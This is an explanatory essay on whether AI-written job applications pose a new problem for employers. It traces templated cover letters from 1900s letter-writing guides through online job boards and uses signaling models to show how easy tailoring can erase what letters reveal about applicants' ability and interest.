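# AI-Written Job Applications and Templated Cover Letters: Is the Problem for Employers New?

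## What a cover letter tells an employer, and the two views of AI-written ones

A cover letter is a letter, usually no longer than a page, that a job applicant sends to an employer with a summary of their education and work. It names the job, explains why the applicant suits it and asks for an interview. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to use a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to write more of it) to produce, in seconds, a letter tailored to a particular job advert. *Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, cites a figure that more than half of job-seekers used these models in their applications by 2024. Employers therefore receive many letters that the applicant barely wrote. They also received many such letters before ChatGPT, adapted from a book of samples or the applicant's previous application,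 so people disagree about whether the problem is new.

### What an application contains and when an employer reads it

Most applications include a résumé (in Britain, a CV), which lists education, past jobs and skills on a page or two. Some employers instead ask every applicant to fill in the same form. The cover letter is usually the only part written in continuous prose and addressed to a particular employer about a particular job.

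The structure of a cover letter has changed little. *Résumés, applications, and cover letters* (Crosby, 1999), a guide for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics updated in 2009, divides the letter into a salutation, an opening that names the job, a body that sets out the applicant's qualifications and a closing that requests an interview. In a sample letter from the guide, a business student applies to a hotel chain for a management traineeship. He writes that the chain's hotels have been landmarks on his travels, then describes his time as a dormitory assistant and as treasurer of a student society. Only the job title and the remark about landmarks tie the letter to that employer, so he could use the rest to apply to a bank.

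CIPD's *Selection methods*, a factsheet from the British professional body for human resources, divides hiring into two main stages, shortlisting and assessment. In shortlisting, which researchers call screening, the employer sorts the applicants on paper and drops most of them. Researchers call the employer's first reply to an applicant, such as a message or an invitation to interview, a callback. Interviews and tests come in the assessment stage. If a cover letter affects the employer's decision, it does so almost entirely before the callback. Novoresume (2026), which sells résumé software and has a stake in the answer, surveyed just over 200 human resources staff. About 40% read the letter after the résumé, 21% read it first and 39% did not read it.

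Crosby warned that one advert could draw dozens or hundreds of responses, and that busy reviewers often spent as little as 30 seconds on a résumé. Application volume is the number of applications per vacancy. Considered applications are the smaller number that the employer looks at.

Hiring on freelance websites follows the same steps, but faster. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) describes the process on Freelancer.com. An employer posts a task, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal, which serves as a cover letter. The site ranks the replies by the workers' past reviews, and the employer reads down the list and often messages a few workers privately before choosing one. Such sites store the text and timing of every application, which makes them convenient for studying the effects of cover letters.

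### Ability, fit and interest

Employers cannot see how well someone will work before hiring them, so they have to guess from what they can see. Economists call visible evidence that helps to predict something hidden a signal. Abbas Nejad and colleagues report that recruiters most often look for four things in letters: motivation for the job, use of language, match with the job and match with the organisation. These can be grouped as ability, fit and interest.

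The writing in a cover letter shows, or seems to show, the applicant's ability. Fit shows in how the applicant connects past work to the requirements in the advert. Interest is harder to judge from a résumé, and employers care about it because a candidate who applied on a whim may turn down the offer or leave early. *How to write a cover letter*, the National Careers Service's public guidance for England, advises applicants to research the company so that the employer can see they are keen. The letter probably matters most for first jobs, when applicants have little to put on a résumé.

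*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) distinguishes two ways an employer can learn from a résumé, and the distinction also applies to cover letters. On what the paper calls the clarity view, good writing makes the facts about a person easier to take in. On the signaling view, the writing is itself evidence, because a careful and capable person is more likely to have produced it. In the example of the student and the hotel, the employer learns that he kept a society's budget just as well if a friend typed the sentence. His fluent writing and his having something to say about the hotels are informative only if a weaker or less keen applicant would not have managed the same.

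So help with writing does no harm on the clarity view and may do some good, while on the signaling view it hides the differences the employer wanted to see. Such a signal works because it is harder or more expensive for weaker candidates to produce, and economists call it a costly signal. Its opposite is cheap talk, a message that takes the sender no effort or money, so the receiver has no reason to believe it. "I am highly motivated" was always cheap talk, but two paragraphs showing a close reading of the firm's recent work were not, at least when someone had to do that reading to write them.

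### Templates, tailoring and tools that write

Tailoring is how closely a letter engages with the particular job. A template letter has little or none, because the applicant writes it once and sends it to many employers with few or no changes. Career advisers have long disagreed about templates. The National Careers Service tells applicants to write a new letter for every job, whereas a textbook from the University of Arkansas tells students to use one draft as a template for numerous jobs, keeping the format and revising some key sentences.

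Generative writing tools are programs built on a language model that draft application text from a job advert and a profile of the applicant. Freelancer.com added one, the AI Bid Writer, in April 2023. With one click, a worker on a qualifying membership plan gets a letter based on the job post and information about the worker, and can edit it or send it unchanged. A general chatbot takes a little more effort. In *I used ChatGPT to write a cover letter* (Berger, 2023), a Fortune journalist pasted in an advert for a copywriter at the Brooklyn Academy of Music, and ChatGPT returned a letter that included a "demonstrated interest in performing arts" and a familiarity with the institution's brand.

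The earlier writing assistant that Wiles and colleagues studied underlined errors and suggested better wording, but it could not compose a paragraph, so the applicant still had to think of something to say.

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that someone applies for 30 jobs and a properly tailored letter takes two hours. Tailoring every letter takes 60 hours. Writing one template in two hours and spending five minutes adjusting it for each job takes four and a half hours, but the letters are generic. With a generative tool, at two minutes a letter, the applicant has 30 tailored letters in one hour. The tool saves three and a half hours compared with the template, which is not much over a job search, and 59 hours compared with real tailoring. Whether the tools look like a small step or a large one depends mostly on which comparison one thinks matters.

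### The view that little has changed

The continuation view, as one may call it, is that AI-written letters give employers more of the same problem they already had. People tend to say this in passing without arguing for it, so the case has to be pieced together.

The argument that the problem is not new begins with the formula cover letters already followed. Applicants learned the four parts of a letter from guides like Crosby's, which told them to echo the advert. The National Careers Service still advises them to match the employer's keywords. *Cover letters*, a mock letter from an exasperated applicant in The Economist, remarks that almost every other applicant has followed the same advice, and that the letter repeats boasts already in the CV. An AI tool that echoes the advert is doing what applicants were told to do by hand.

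Employers skimmed applications. One interviewee in The Lowdown Blog (2023) guessed that two-thirds of hiring managers only check that the applicant sent the letter they asked for, which fits with the 30 seconds that Crosby gave a résumé. If most readers check only that, an AI-written letter passes as well as any other. In that case, the tools bring employers more applications, and more polished ones, but employers handle them as they did before.

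Some commentators come close to this position. In 2023, when the tools were new, Juan Pablo Gonzalez of the consulting firm Korn Ferry told Berger that AI-written letters were "in many ways an evolution" of a process that technology already assisted, and pointed to the long use of templates. Beena Ammanath, who directs an AI institute at the consultancy Deloitte, told her the same year that AI might be the next step after handwriting, typewriters and Word documents, and that letters had been losing their purpose since applicants began applying through online job boards. *The Perils of Using AI to Tell Your Story*, course material from Kibo School, says more bluntly that AI "isn't actually the issue" and has only worsened an old problem, the need to stand out. Its example is Google's internship programme, which drew more than 125,000 applications in 2019.

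Typewriters, Word and templates all made it quicker to produce a letter, but applicants still had to work out what to say to a particular employer. Someone could therefore accept the whole history and still think that AI tools have done something new.

### The view that the problem is distinct

Judd Kessler, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues in an essay for the school's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton, that a cover letter used to signal both a candidate's quality and their interest in the role. Good letters were difficult to write and took hours, so only strong candidates who badly wanted a job would tailor them fully. Now anyone can produce one in minutes, and a candidate can send out hundreds. Kessler told Gioino (2026) in *AI killed the cover letter* that what had been a costly signal had become cheap talk.

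Kessler has been choosing research assistants for 15 years, and he said that "all of the best cover letters" had arrived in the previous 12 months. They all discuss his research. He used to take that as a sign of motivation, but he no longer does, since he doubts that all these applicants have read the papers. This is one professor's experience, with applicants who have good reason to flatter him, but it shows how the distinct problem differs from the old one, in that the letters are excellent and he still learns nothing from them.

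In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert argue that a worker who suited a job and wanted it could once show this by sending a customised letter when others sent generic ones. They reason that employers may lose this way of telling applicants apart if everyone can customise letters for nothing. Abbas Nejad and colleagues go further and describe "a novel form of mismatch" between workers and jobs. They argue that writing aids that only correct text preserve the link between a letter and its writer's ability, while language models blur it.

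Recruiters' complaints do not always fit this account. David Berwick, director of the recruitment agency Adria Solutions, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that letters stop being a useful signal when 40 out of 50 seem to come from the same machine. An employer who received 40 templated letters in 1999 could have made the same complaint, but could still have picked out the other ten. Kessler similarly says that there used to be "a few good cover letters" and that these identified the best candidates. The distinct-problem view can therefore hold even if most letters were always formulaic, as long as a minority of applicants took trouble over theirs and employers noticed.

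### Four tests that separate the views

The disagreement depends on facts that researchers can check, starting with whether cover letters gave employers useful information before AI tools arrived. If employers ignored the letters, or if people who wrote careful ones did the job no better than people who sent templates, AI could not have made letters much less useful. Callback rates alone cannot settle this, because employers may favor tailored letters even if those letters don't predict job performance. Researchers also need to know how the people hired performed.

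If cover letters did carry information, the second test is whether they carry less now. Under the continuation view, the link between a tailored letter and a callback or good job performance should have stayed about as strong, because templates had already weakened it. Under the distinct-problem view, that link should have weakened soon after applicants got AI tools. Comparing the periods before and after requires care, because language models may also have changed how productive workers are and which tasks employers hire for.

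The third test is application volume, where the continuation view predicts trouble from more letters of the same sort. A rise in applications would not by itself show that the problem is of a new kind, and Kessler's problem would exist even if he received no more letters than before. A weak job market also makes people apply more widely, so the important questions are how much of any rise the tools cause and whether carefully considered applications rise too.

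The last test is whether hiring gets worse. Even if letters become useless, an employer may choose as well as before by using interviews or work samples, at some extra cost. AI tools might even help. In the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026), the effect depends on which applicants gain most from the tools. Employers judge less accurately when the tools lift weak applicants' letters to the level of strong ones, but more accurately when strong applicants gain far more than weak ones, because the gap between them widens. It also matters whose outcome one measures, since an able applicant can lose a job to a weaker one and the employer may never find out.

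## Templates, writing services and one-click applications before ChatGPT

A job applicant has to write a letter, send it to the employer and tailor it to the job, which means working out what the employer wants and what to say about it. The view that AI-written applications continue an older problem is strongest if earlier tools had already made all three tasks easy by 2022. Applicants had been using tools to help with this work for more than a century, starting with books of letters to copy.

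### Model letters

*The New Century Standard Letter-Writer* (1900), by Alfred Chambers, contains 378 model letters for occasions from ordering goods to turning down a marriage proposal. More than a dozen are job applications, including ones for a bookkeeper, a stenographer, a hotel manager, a governess and a housemaid. In one, a bookkeeper answering a newspaper advert says he is confident that he is qualified, gives his age as 32 and names his last employers. Chambers told learners to copy out a model, a dozen times or more if necessary, until their own page closely resembled it, and said the models would also supply the content. Applicants who used a model did not have to compose a letter, but they still had to write out and post every copy.

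Crowther's *How to Write Letters* (1922) contains something closer to a modern template. Its model letter for a would-be secretary begins with general remarks about experience and adaptability, then gives the instruction "(Here set out the experience.)" and ends with a paragraph on salary. An applicant could fill the gap once and send the result to any firm that needed a secretary. The model for a sales manager was too specific to reuse this way. Its writer has heard of the vacancy from a named acquaintance, argues that farmers in Western Illinois are ready to buy new equipment, and explains that his sales system would suit the firm's harrows. A reader could learn from it what a good letter contains, but had to supply the details for their own application.

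Generic letters are older than tailored ones. In *Origins of Job Application Forms and Some Types of Job Interviews*, Gershon (2018) draws on a 1998 dissertation by Erik Thelen to trace the change. The US Army made standard application forms widespread from 1917. Before forms and résumés supplied the basic facts about an applicant, a letter could be fairly generic. In the 1920s, advice writers began urging applicants to address each letter to the particular company, ideally to a named person there. For The Paris Review's *The Art of the Cover Letter* (2021), A-J Aronstein, who runs the careers office at Barnard College, found a New York Times advert from August 1955 for a guide to writing "the covering letter". Such guides flooded bookshops by the 1990s, according to HuffPost.

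People complained about the resulting sameness early on. In the textbook *Advanced Business Correspondence* (1921), Hotchkiss and Kilduff warned against openings such as "Having seen your advertisement", which they thought too worn to interest anyone. Their own sample letter is hardly more personal. In it, a Yale student tells an advertising agency that he is writing chiefly because he has learned it ranks among the best in New York. He could have sent the same compliment to any agency in the city, and a language model might well produce it today.

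### Help from other people

Hotchkiss and Kilduff also told applicants to have their letters typed, by a public stenographer if necessary, even if they could barely afford it. They thought an applicant who did this might have to write only two letters to get a job instead of ten. Typed letters stood out because most applicants still wrote by hand, so the advantage was bound to disappear once everybody typed.

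Employers in 1921 already worried about who had written the letters they received. Some adverts for clerks and bookkeepers asked applicants to reply in their own handwriting. In their textbook, Hotchkiss and Kilduff explain that the employer usually wanted to see whether the applicant's writing was neat, but sometimes wanted to be sure that the applicant, "not some older person", had written the letter. They advised applicants to have the letter typed anyway and add a few handwritten lines at the end, which got around this check on authorship. They also stated the signaling view, writing that "a good letter is seldom written by an ordinary applicant" and that the employer knows it.

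Careers offices gave students this help for free. Aronstein describes correcting students' letters line by line, cutting phrases such as "I am detail-oriented" and finding something usable in the rest. The prose an employer admires in such a letter is therefore partly the careers office's work. Professional résumé writers sell similar help to people without a careers office. Spelling and grammar software, including the assistant that Wiles and colleagues tested, did the lightest editing for almost nothing.

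A good human helper makes a letter easier to write and can also make it easier to tailor, since an adviser can read the advert and suggest what to say. Among the older aids, this is the nearest equivalent to a generative writing tool. The helper has to spend time on each letter, though, and a client who wants 30 tailored letters has to pay for 30. Applicants with money or a place at a good college could get this help for the few jobs they cared about most, but it was never a practical way to send hundreds of tailored letters.

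### Sending more applications

Businesses were sending mass letters that looked personally addressed long before job-seekers could. Hotchkiss and Kilduff describe sales letters that went to as many as 100,000 people, with each recipient's name and address typed in to match the printed text, so that readers would suspect a personal letter and open it. The National Cash Register Company reportedly sent 1.6 million letters in one mailing. Mail merge, a word-processing feature that inserts names and addresses from a list into copies of one letter, later let anyone with a home computer send letters that looked tailored, and do it more cheaply.

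Large piles of poor applications are not new either. Hotchkiss and Kilduff describe employers who received 50 to 150 letters for a job and picked out the five or ten best-looking ones without reading the rest. In *Incomplete Applications*, a 1929 letter to the Auckland Star, an employer wrote that one advert had drawn 94 replies and that 37 had gone straight into the bin because the applicants had left out their names. Another New Zealand employer complained in the Evening Star's *Applications for Jobs* (1938) that 30 people had answered an advert, but only three came during the two days set aside to meet them. Two letters to newspapers cannot show how common such trouble was, but employers were already complaining of careless and uninterested applicants before the Second World War.

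The internet then made applications much easier still to send. *Wiring the Labor Market* (Autor, 2001) cites estimates of more than 3,000 job boards, websites where employers post vacancies and applicants post résumés. The largest, Monster.com, listed 430,000 jobs and 3.9 million résumés in August 2000. In 1998, about 15% of unemployed American job-seekers were already using the internet regularly to look for work. Job boards also made vacancies easier to find, which is a small part of fitting an application to a job, but the applicant still had to write something about each one.

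One-click applying went further by sending the applicant's stored profile to the employer, often without a letter. In an essay from the company Rodeo, the writer remembers spending three or four hours on each of half a dozen internship applications before LinkedIn and other boards introduced one-click applications and the number of applicants per role rose. This is one company's recollection, so it is weak evidence for the size of the change. The spread of job boards is better documented. Statistics Canada data cited by Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, show that employers used online boards for 67% of Canadian vacancies in 2015, 76% in 2019 and 79% in 2024, so most of the move online was over before generative tools existed.

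### What economists expected from online job search

Economists were mostly hopeful about new job-search technologies. Sanchez Cumming, Bahn and Zickuhr (2022), in *How new job-search technologies are affecting the U.S. labor market*, note that several scholars around 2000 thought better information would help workers and employers find each other. Autor reasoned that when searching is easier, workers and firms can consider more possible matches and be choosier about which they accept, and that better matches raise output, wages and profits. Easier search should usually reduce unemployment as well, although greater choosiness can cancel that gain.

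Autor also saw the problem that employers complain of now. He argued that facts such as degrees and past jobs are easy to convey over the internet, whereas motivation and fit are hard to judge without meeting the person. Applicants often know whether they suit a job, and those who know they are poor candidates will not bother to apply if it takes some effort. If it takes almost no effort, they apply anyway, and the employer has to do the sorting. Autor reported that excess applications already seemed to be normal for online vacancies, with employers describing unmanageable numbers of résumés, sometimes several from the same person. He expected firms to introduce new hurdles, and gave the example of a recruitment site that warned applicants to expect a process lasting 30 to 60 minutes.

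Autor's best evidence came from American colleges, which had adopted online applications several years before employers. Applications rose by an estimated 30% between 1998 and 2000, five times as fast as the number of applicants, and the increase was attributed partly to online forms. Because students could now apply in bulk, colleges were less sure who really wanted to come. The share of students admitted by "early decision", under which applicants promise to attend if accepted, had doubled in five years to between 25% and 40%. Autor thought this might be a response to the uncertainty, though he noted other possible causes.

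This is close to Kessler's complaint about his research assistants, and it happened without any software that could write. It supports the continuation view, at least as far as interest is concerned. But in Autor's account, the act of applying lost its value as a sign of interest, while employers could still look for that interest in a carefully tailored letter.

### Why more applications did not mean faster hiring

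*Job Applications and Labor Market Flows* (Birinci, See and Wee, 2023) compares two American household surveys, from 1979–80 and 2013–19. Among unemployed people aged 25 to 65 who had sent at least one application, the median number sent per month rose from 2.7 to 7. The rise appears across demographic groups and remains after accounting for the state of the economy. The comparison doesn't show when in those decades the rise happened. Birinci, See and Wee think improvements in information technology since the 1980s were one of the main causes.

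Although unemployed Americans came to apply for more than twice as many jobs, the rate at which they found work shows no long-run rise since the 1980s. The surveys suggest two reasons. Applicants were competing with more people for each vacancy, and the share who received no offers in a month rose from 38% to 43%. They also became more likely to turn offers down. Among people with at most one offer in a month, the share accepting fell from 76% to 58%.

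Matches did last longer, as the monthly rate at which people moved from work into unemployment fell from 4.1% to 2.3%. Birinci and colleagues explain this with a model in which an employer cannot tell good applicants from bad ones without spending resources to evaluate them. The employer picks at random when there are few applicants, but evaluates them when there are many, because the chance that at least one is excellent is then high enough to make it worthwhile.

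Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in ten is excellent. An employer who picks at random hires an excellent one 10% of the time, however many people apply. An employer who checks every applicant hires an excellent one 27% of the time with three applicants and 57% with eight. The gain from checking grows from 17 percentage points to 47, so more employers check, and they hire people who suit the job and stay in it. When Birinci and colleagues raise only the number of applications in their model, the rate of job loss falls by 15%, about a third of the real decline.

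This history is fairly encouraging for employers, because a long rise in application volume seems to have gone with better hiring. That result depends on employers being able to identify good applicants at a reasonable cost. In a version of the paper's model where they cannot do so at any cost, more applications substantially lower the rate at which people find jobs. The model also leaves out cover letters, and employers learn nothing from an application until they pay to investigate it. The paper is therefore good evidence about application volume, but it doesn't show whether letters helped employers sort applicants.

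### Whether employers read the letters

Sending employers matched applications, with and without a tailored letter, and counting the callbacks would directly test whether tailoring helped. Field evidence of this kind from before 2022 is thin. Kessler, writing for Knowledge at Wharton, reports an estimate that including a letter of recommendation, a different document, raised employment and earnings by around 10% to 15%. Employers evidently responded to some letters, but a recommendation carries weight because a former employer vouches for the applicant, which a cover letter doesn't offer.

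The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which record what people say they do. In 2014 the Society for Human Resource Management, an American professional association, surveyed more than 400 human resources staff. According to a Macmillan textbook, more than 40%, but less than half, called the cover letter important or very important, and organisations with fewer than 500 employees were especially likely to value it. The association had no obvious reason to inflate the answer, although its members may well overstate how carefully they read cover letters.

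Applicants had doubts too. Aronstein's students told him "No one will read this" about their letters, and he suspected that he might be their only reader. *The Revolt Against the Cover Letter* (2022), published by the consulting firm Korn Ferry seven months before ChatGPT came out, cites a ResumeLab survey in which only 38% of applicants attached a letter, although almost every advert asked for one. ResumeLab sells help with résumés and letters, and Korn Ferry sells career coaching, so both had a commercial interest in the subject. Many human resources officials quietly admitted to Korn Ferry that they questioned the value of letters for many kinds of jobs. Fortune (2012) had asked a decade earlier whether the cover letter was dying.

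The surveys are consistent with a labor market in which many employers ignored cover letters and a large minority cared about them. On the first of the four tests, then, letters may have carried some information. If most applicants really sent no letter, the few who sent a good one may have stood out more than they would have in 1921. The surveys don't show that those applicants did the job better.

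### The part that stayed manual

Hotchkiss and Kilduff used an advert for a correspondence clerk to show how an applicant should answer it. The applicant lists what the employer wants, in this case youth, good English and sound business judgment, and what the employer asks to be told, such as education and salary. The applicant then decides how to meet each point, which points matter most and what order to put them in. Hotchkiss and Kilduff ranked English as most important for this job because the clerk would eventually have to correct other people's letters.

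An applicant in 2021 had to go through much the same steps. Information about what an employer wanted could change how people applied, but they still had to make the changes themselves. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* reports a field experiment on a large online labor market in which job-seekers who could see how much employers were willing to pay for experience used that information to choose where to apply and to adjust the wages they asked for.

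Writing and sending job applications had been getting easier for a century before ChatGPT, which is the best historical evidence that the problem for employers is not new. Tailoring an application to a particular job was easier only for people who could get someone else to do it. Employers therefore received more applications, but the number of closely tailored letters still depended on how many hours people were willing to spend on them.

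## Why a letter that takes effort carries information, and what happens when it takes none

Economists have an explanation of why the hours that applicants spent on tailoring were useful to employers, and it comes from work on education.

### Spence's argument

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer may not find out how productive someone is until long after the hire. Beforehand, the employer can see some traits that applicants cannot change, such as age, and others that they can change at a cost, such as years of education. Spence called only the second kind signals. He argued that a signal distinguishes applicants only if sending it costs the less productive ones more, counting time and mental strain as well as money.

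In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else, so getting enough education raises pay by 1. If the employer requires 1.5 units, the education would cost less productive workers 1.5, which is more than they would gain, so they don't get it. It costs more productive workers only 0.75, so they do. Any requirement between one and two units gives the same result. Education teaches nobody anything in this example, but it lets the employer tell the two groups apart, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief that educated workers are more productive.

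The same reasoning applies to letters. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them suit it. A suited applicant can tailor a letter in one hour, because they know the work and have relevant things to say. An unsuited applicant needs four hours to read up on the field and make thin experience look relevant. Suppose also that a tailored letter improves the chance of an interview by enough to be worth two hours of any applicant's time. The suited applicants will then tailor their letters and the unsuited ones will send something generic, so the employer gets 20 tailored letters, all from people who suit the job.

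This sorting works as long as tailoring a letter is worth between one and four hours of an applicant's time. If employers barely read letters and tailoring is worth only half an hour, nobody tailors their letter. If the job is so attractive that a better chance of getting it is worth five hours, everybody does. In both cases, the employer learns nothing from the letters.

Spence noted that a signal can work for some jobs and fail for others, because how hard it is to send may depend on one ability but not another. A fluent writer can tailor a letter quickly whether or not they can weld or write software. So letters may never have revealed much about applicants for jobs that involve little writing, and if so, employers filling those jobs lose little information when AI writes the letters.

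### What a free template does, and what a free tool does

Now suppose that everyone gets a free template. It takes no time to send, but the employer recognises it as generic and gives it no credit. Tailoring a letter still takes suited applicants one hour and unsuited ones four, so the same 20 people do it. If another 100 unsuited people apply because of the template, the employer has 200 letters to go through instead of 100, but the 20 tailored ones still come from suited applicants.

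Help from other people weakened the signal more. If 10 of the 80 unsuited applicants can get a tailored letter for under two hours of their own time, with help from a careers adviser or a paid writer, the employer receives 30 tailored letters, 20 of them from suited applicants. An applicant who sends a tailored letter then has a two-in-three chance of suiting the job. Before ChatGPT, employers probably had a similarly useful but imperfect signal.

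A tool that tailors letters without effort from the applicant has the same effect on a larger scale. If half of the 80 unsuited applicants use one, 60 applicants send tailored letters, and only 20 of them, or one in three, are suited. If all 80 use one, every letter is tailored, and an applicant with a tailored letter has a one-in-five chance of being suited, the same as an applicant picked at random.

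The tool doesn't have to remove all the effort to do this. Unsuited applicants start to tailor their letters as soon as it takes less than the two hours it is worth to them. They still wouldn't tailor if spelling software cut the time from four hours to three, but they would all start at once if a tool cut it to five minutes. This could explain why decades of better writing aids did little visible harm to the signal and then one more aid did a lot, although real applicants differ, so the change would be less abrupt than in the example.

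These figures also understate the damage, because they hold the benefit of a tailored letter at two hours. Employers who notice that only a third of tailored letters come from suited people will presumably give them less credit. If the benefit falls in proportion to that share, it drops to 40 minutes, less than the hour a suited applicant needs to write a letter by hand. Suited applicants without the tool would then stop tailoring. In the example, this happens once more than 20 of the 80 unsuited applicants have the tool, so the signal could collapse well before everybody uses AI.

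Employers would not immediately notice that tailored letters had stopped carrying information. In Spence's account, an employer revises its beliefs only as it hires people and finds out how well they work, so one that hires a few people a year could go on rewarding such letters for some time.

Some applicants gain when a signal fails. Suppose 80% of the workers in Spence's example are less productive. If the employer can't tell who they are, it pays everyone the average of 1.2, which leaves the less productive workers better off by 0.2. The more productive workers lose their higher wage but no longer bear the cost of education. If the employer had required 1.8 units of education, they would have kept only 1.1 after that cost, so in that case they gain too. Letters also take applicants hours to write, and some may be glad to stop. The harm falls on employers and on suited applicants who could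 send the signal with little effort.

### When the tool helps some applicants more than others

In the worked example, the tool makes an unsuited applicant's letter indistinguishable from a suited one's. Real tools help some people more than others, and the model in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* starts from this difference. It describes the quality of a letter as a sum:

letter quality = effort + expertise + boost + noise

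The employer wants to know the applicant's expertise. The boost is how much the tool improves this applicant's letter, and it is zero without the tool. Noise covers luck, such as a good or bad day. The employer knows whether applicants have the tool but cannot see how much it helped any one of them.

Unlike in Spence's model, the amount of effort doesn't distinguish applicants. An extra unit of effort improves everyone's letter equally and is equally burdensome for everyone, so all applicants choose the same amount. The employer can work out that amount and subtract its effect on the letters. Experts stand out because they write better letters with the same effort.

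The employer then makes its best guess at each applicant's expertise. Its average error, measured as the squared gap between the guess and the truth, is

average error = (1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise

where ρ is the correlation between letter quality and expertise, and the variance is a measure of how widely expertise is spread around its average. If ρ is 1, the letter reveals expertise perfectly and the error is zero. If ρ is 0, the employer can do no better than to guess the average for everyone.

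If expertise has a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 0.5, the quality of letters written without a tool has a variance of 1.5. Expertise accounts for 1 of that 1.5, so ρ² is 0.67 and the error is 0.33. Without letters, an employer's error would be 1, so reading them removes two-thirds of its uncertainty.

With a tool whose boost also has a variance of 1, the result depends on the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive if experts tend to gain more from the tool and negative if they gain less. With these variances it can be anything from −1 to +1. Writing c for the covariance, the variance of letter quality becomes 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 2c, and

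ρ² = (1 + c)² / (2.5 + 2c)

If the boost is unrelated to expertise, c is 0, ρ² is 1/2.5 = 0.40 and the error rises to 0.60. If weaker applicants gain more and c is −0.5, ρ² is 0.25/1.5 = 0.17 and the error is 0.83. If stronger applicants gain much more and c is +1, ρ² is 4/4.5 = 0.89 and the error falls to 0.11, a third of its level before the tool.

| Situation | Covariance | Variance of letter quality | ρ² | Average error |
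|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | none | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tool helps weaker applicants more | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Boost unrelated to expertise | 0 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Break-even point | +0.55 | 3.6 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tool helps stronger applicants much more | +1 | 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The tool breaks even for employers when ρ² equals its value without the tool, 2/3. This condition simplifies to 3c² + 2c − 2 = 0, which has the solutions 0.55 and −1.22. The covariance c cannot go below −1, so only 0.55 matters. The tool helps employers if the covariance is above 0.55 and harms them if it is below. Both variances are 1 in this example, so the covariance is also the correlation, and a correlation of 0.55 is fairly high. The tool therefore won't help employers if experts gain only slightly more from it than other people.

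In the negative solution, the tool makes experts' letters so much worse than everyone else's that the employer could find the experts by looking for bad letters. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* treats this case as possible in principle but unlikely.

How much the boost varies between applicants matters more than its size. If a tool improved every letter equally, the employer could subtract the improvement and its error would stay at 0.33. If the boost varied a little, with a variance of 0.25, and was unrelated to expertise, the error would be 0.43. The break-even covariance would also fall to 0.19. This suggests that a spelling checker, whose help is limited, was less harmful than a tool that turns a blank page into a good letter for some people and does little for others. The model puts no upper limit on letter quality, though. If quality does have a limit, even an equal boost will push many applicants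 to it, and the employer will no longer be able to tell them apart.

### What employers may notice

Employers may be wrong to feel reassured by variety in the letters they receive. Recruiters often complain that AI-written letters all sound alike, but in the model, letters become more alike only if the tool helps weaker applicants much more than stronger ones. In the example, that means a covariance below −0.5 between the boost and expertise. At exactly −0.5, letters vary as much as before the tool, but the employer's error is two and a half times as large. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, letters vary more than before, and the employer still does worse.

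Applicants also adjust their effort in proportion to the weight employers give a letter's quality. If the tool's boost is unrelated to expertise, that weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40 for each extra point of quality, so applicants put in 40% less effort of their own. The average letter still improves as long as the tool adds more quality than the lost effort takes away. That would explain why Kessler received the best letters of his career and learned nothing from them.

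The weight can mislead researchers too. At a covariance of +1, employers give each point of letter quality a weight of 0.44, down from 0.67 without the tool, even though their judgments are much more accurate. Letter quality now varies so much that a one-point difference means less, but many more points separate a strong applicant from a weak one. So a weaker response to good letters after the arrival of AI does not by itself show that employers learn less from them.

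### Which way the boost goes

The tools might help weaker applicants more, because someone who knows nothing about consulting can get a consultant's vocabulary in seconds, while a good consultant who writes well has less to gain. But an expert can give a chatbot better material. An engineer can describe a real project, ask for the right details and catch claims that another engineer would find absurd.

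*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* illustrates this with an informal art experiment by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. She and a trained artist each produced work with and without DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing who had made them. Both did better with DALL·E, but the artist improved more, because the artist could ask for particular techniques and refer to art history. Abram said the tool had given her new skills and the artist "superpowers". One artist and one amateur are not much evidence, and in the paper's own experiments with job applicants and entrepreneurs, AI helped non-experts slightly more overall.

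The model also assumes that the employer values expertise and doesn't care how well an applicant uses AI. But if a job consists largely of writing with AI, that skill is part of what the employer is looking for, and a letter that reveals it is informative. The model also leaves out fit. It ranks applicants from worse to better, but an applicant may suit one firm and not another. The paper suggests that AI might be more helpful where fit matters, because applicants have less reason to pretend to suit a job that they don't, although some would still have an incentive to do so.

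### Interest is a separate signal

Spence's argument depends on a signal being harder for some applicants to produce than for others. A letter can also show that someone wants the job, and that depends on some applicants valuing the job more than others do. Suppose that all 100 applicants are equally able and can each tailor a letter in an hour. Twenty of them badly want this job and would spend up to two hours to improve their chances. The other 80 are applying everywhere and would spend at most half an hour. Only the 20 tailor their letters. With a tool that takes five minutes, all 100 do, and the employer can no longer tell from the letters who is keen.

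Easy tailoring therefore weakens letters as signals of both ability and interest. They no longer show ability because suited and unsuited applicants need the same effort to write one, and that effort is so small that even an indifferent applicant will make it. In the favourable case in the model above, a tool that helps experts most could make ability easier to see, but it would not do the same for interest, because keen and casual applicants would both still get their letters without effort.

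Generative writing tools hide both an applicant's ability and their interest in the job, while older aids usually hid one more than the other. Help from a careers office hid ability, but making an appointment and revising a draft still showed some interest. One-click applications hid interest but didn't help a weak applicant write.

The model in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?* (Gans, 2024) applies to cover letters. A sender can put effort into making a message easier to take in, and a receiver with limited attention decides whether to read it. If only senders with something valuable to offer find the effort worthwhile, the receiver can read the polished messages and ignore the rest. This is the model's best outcome for the receiver.

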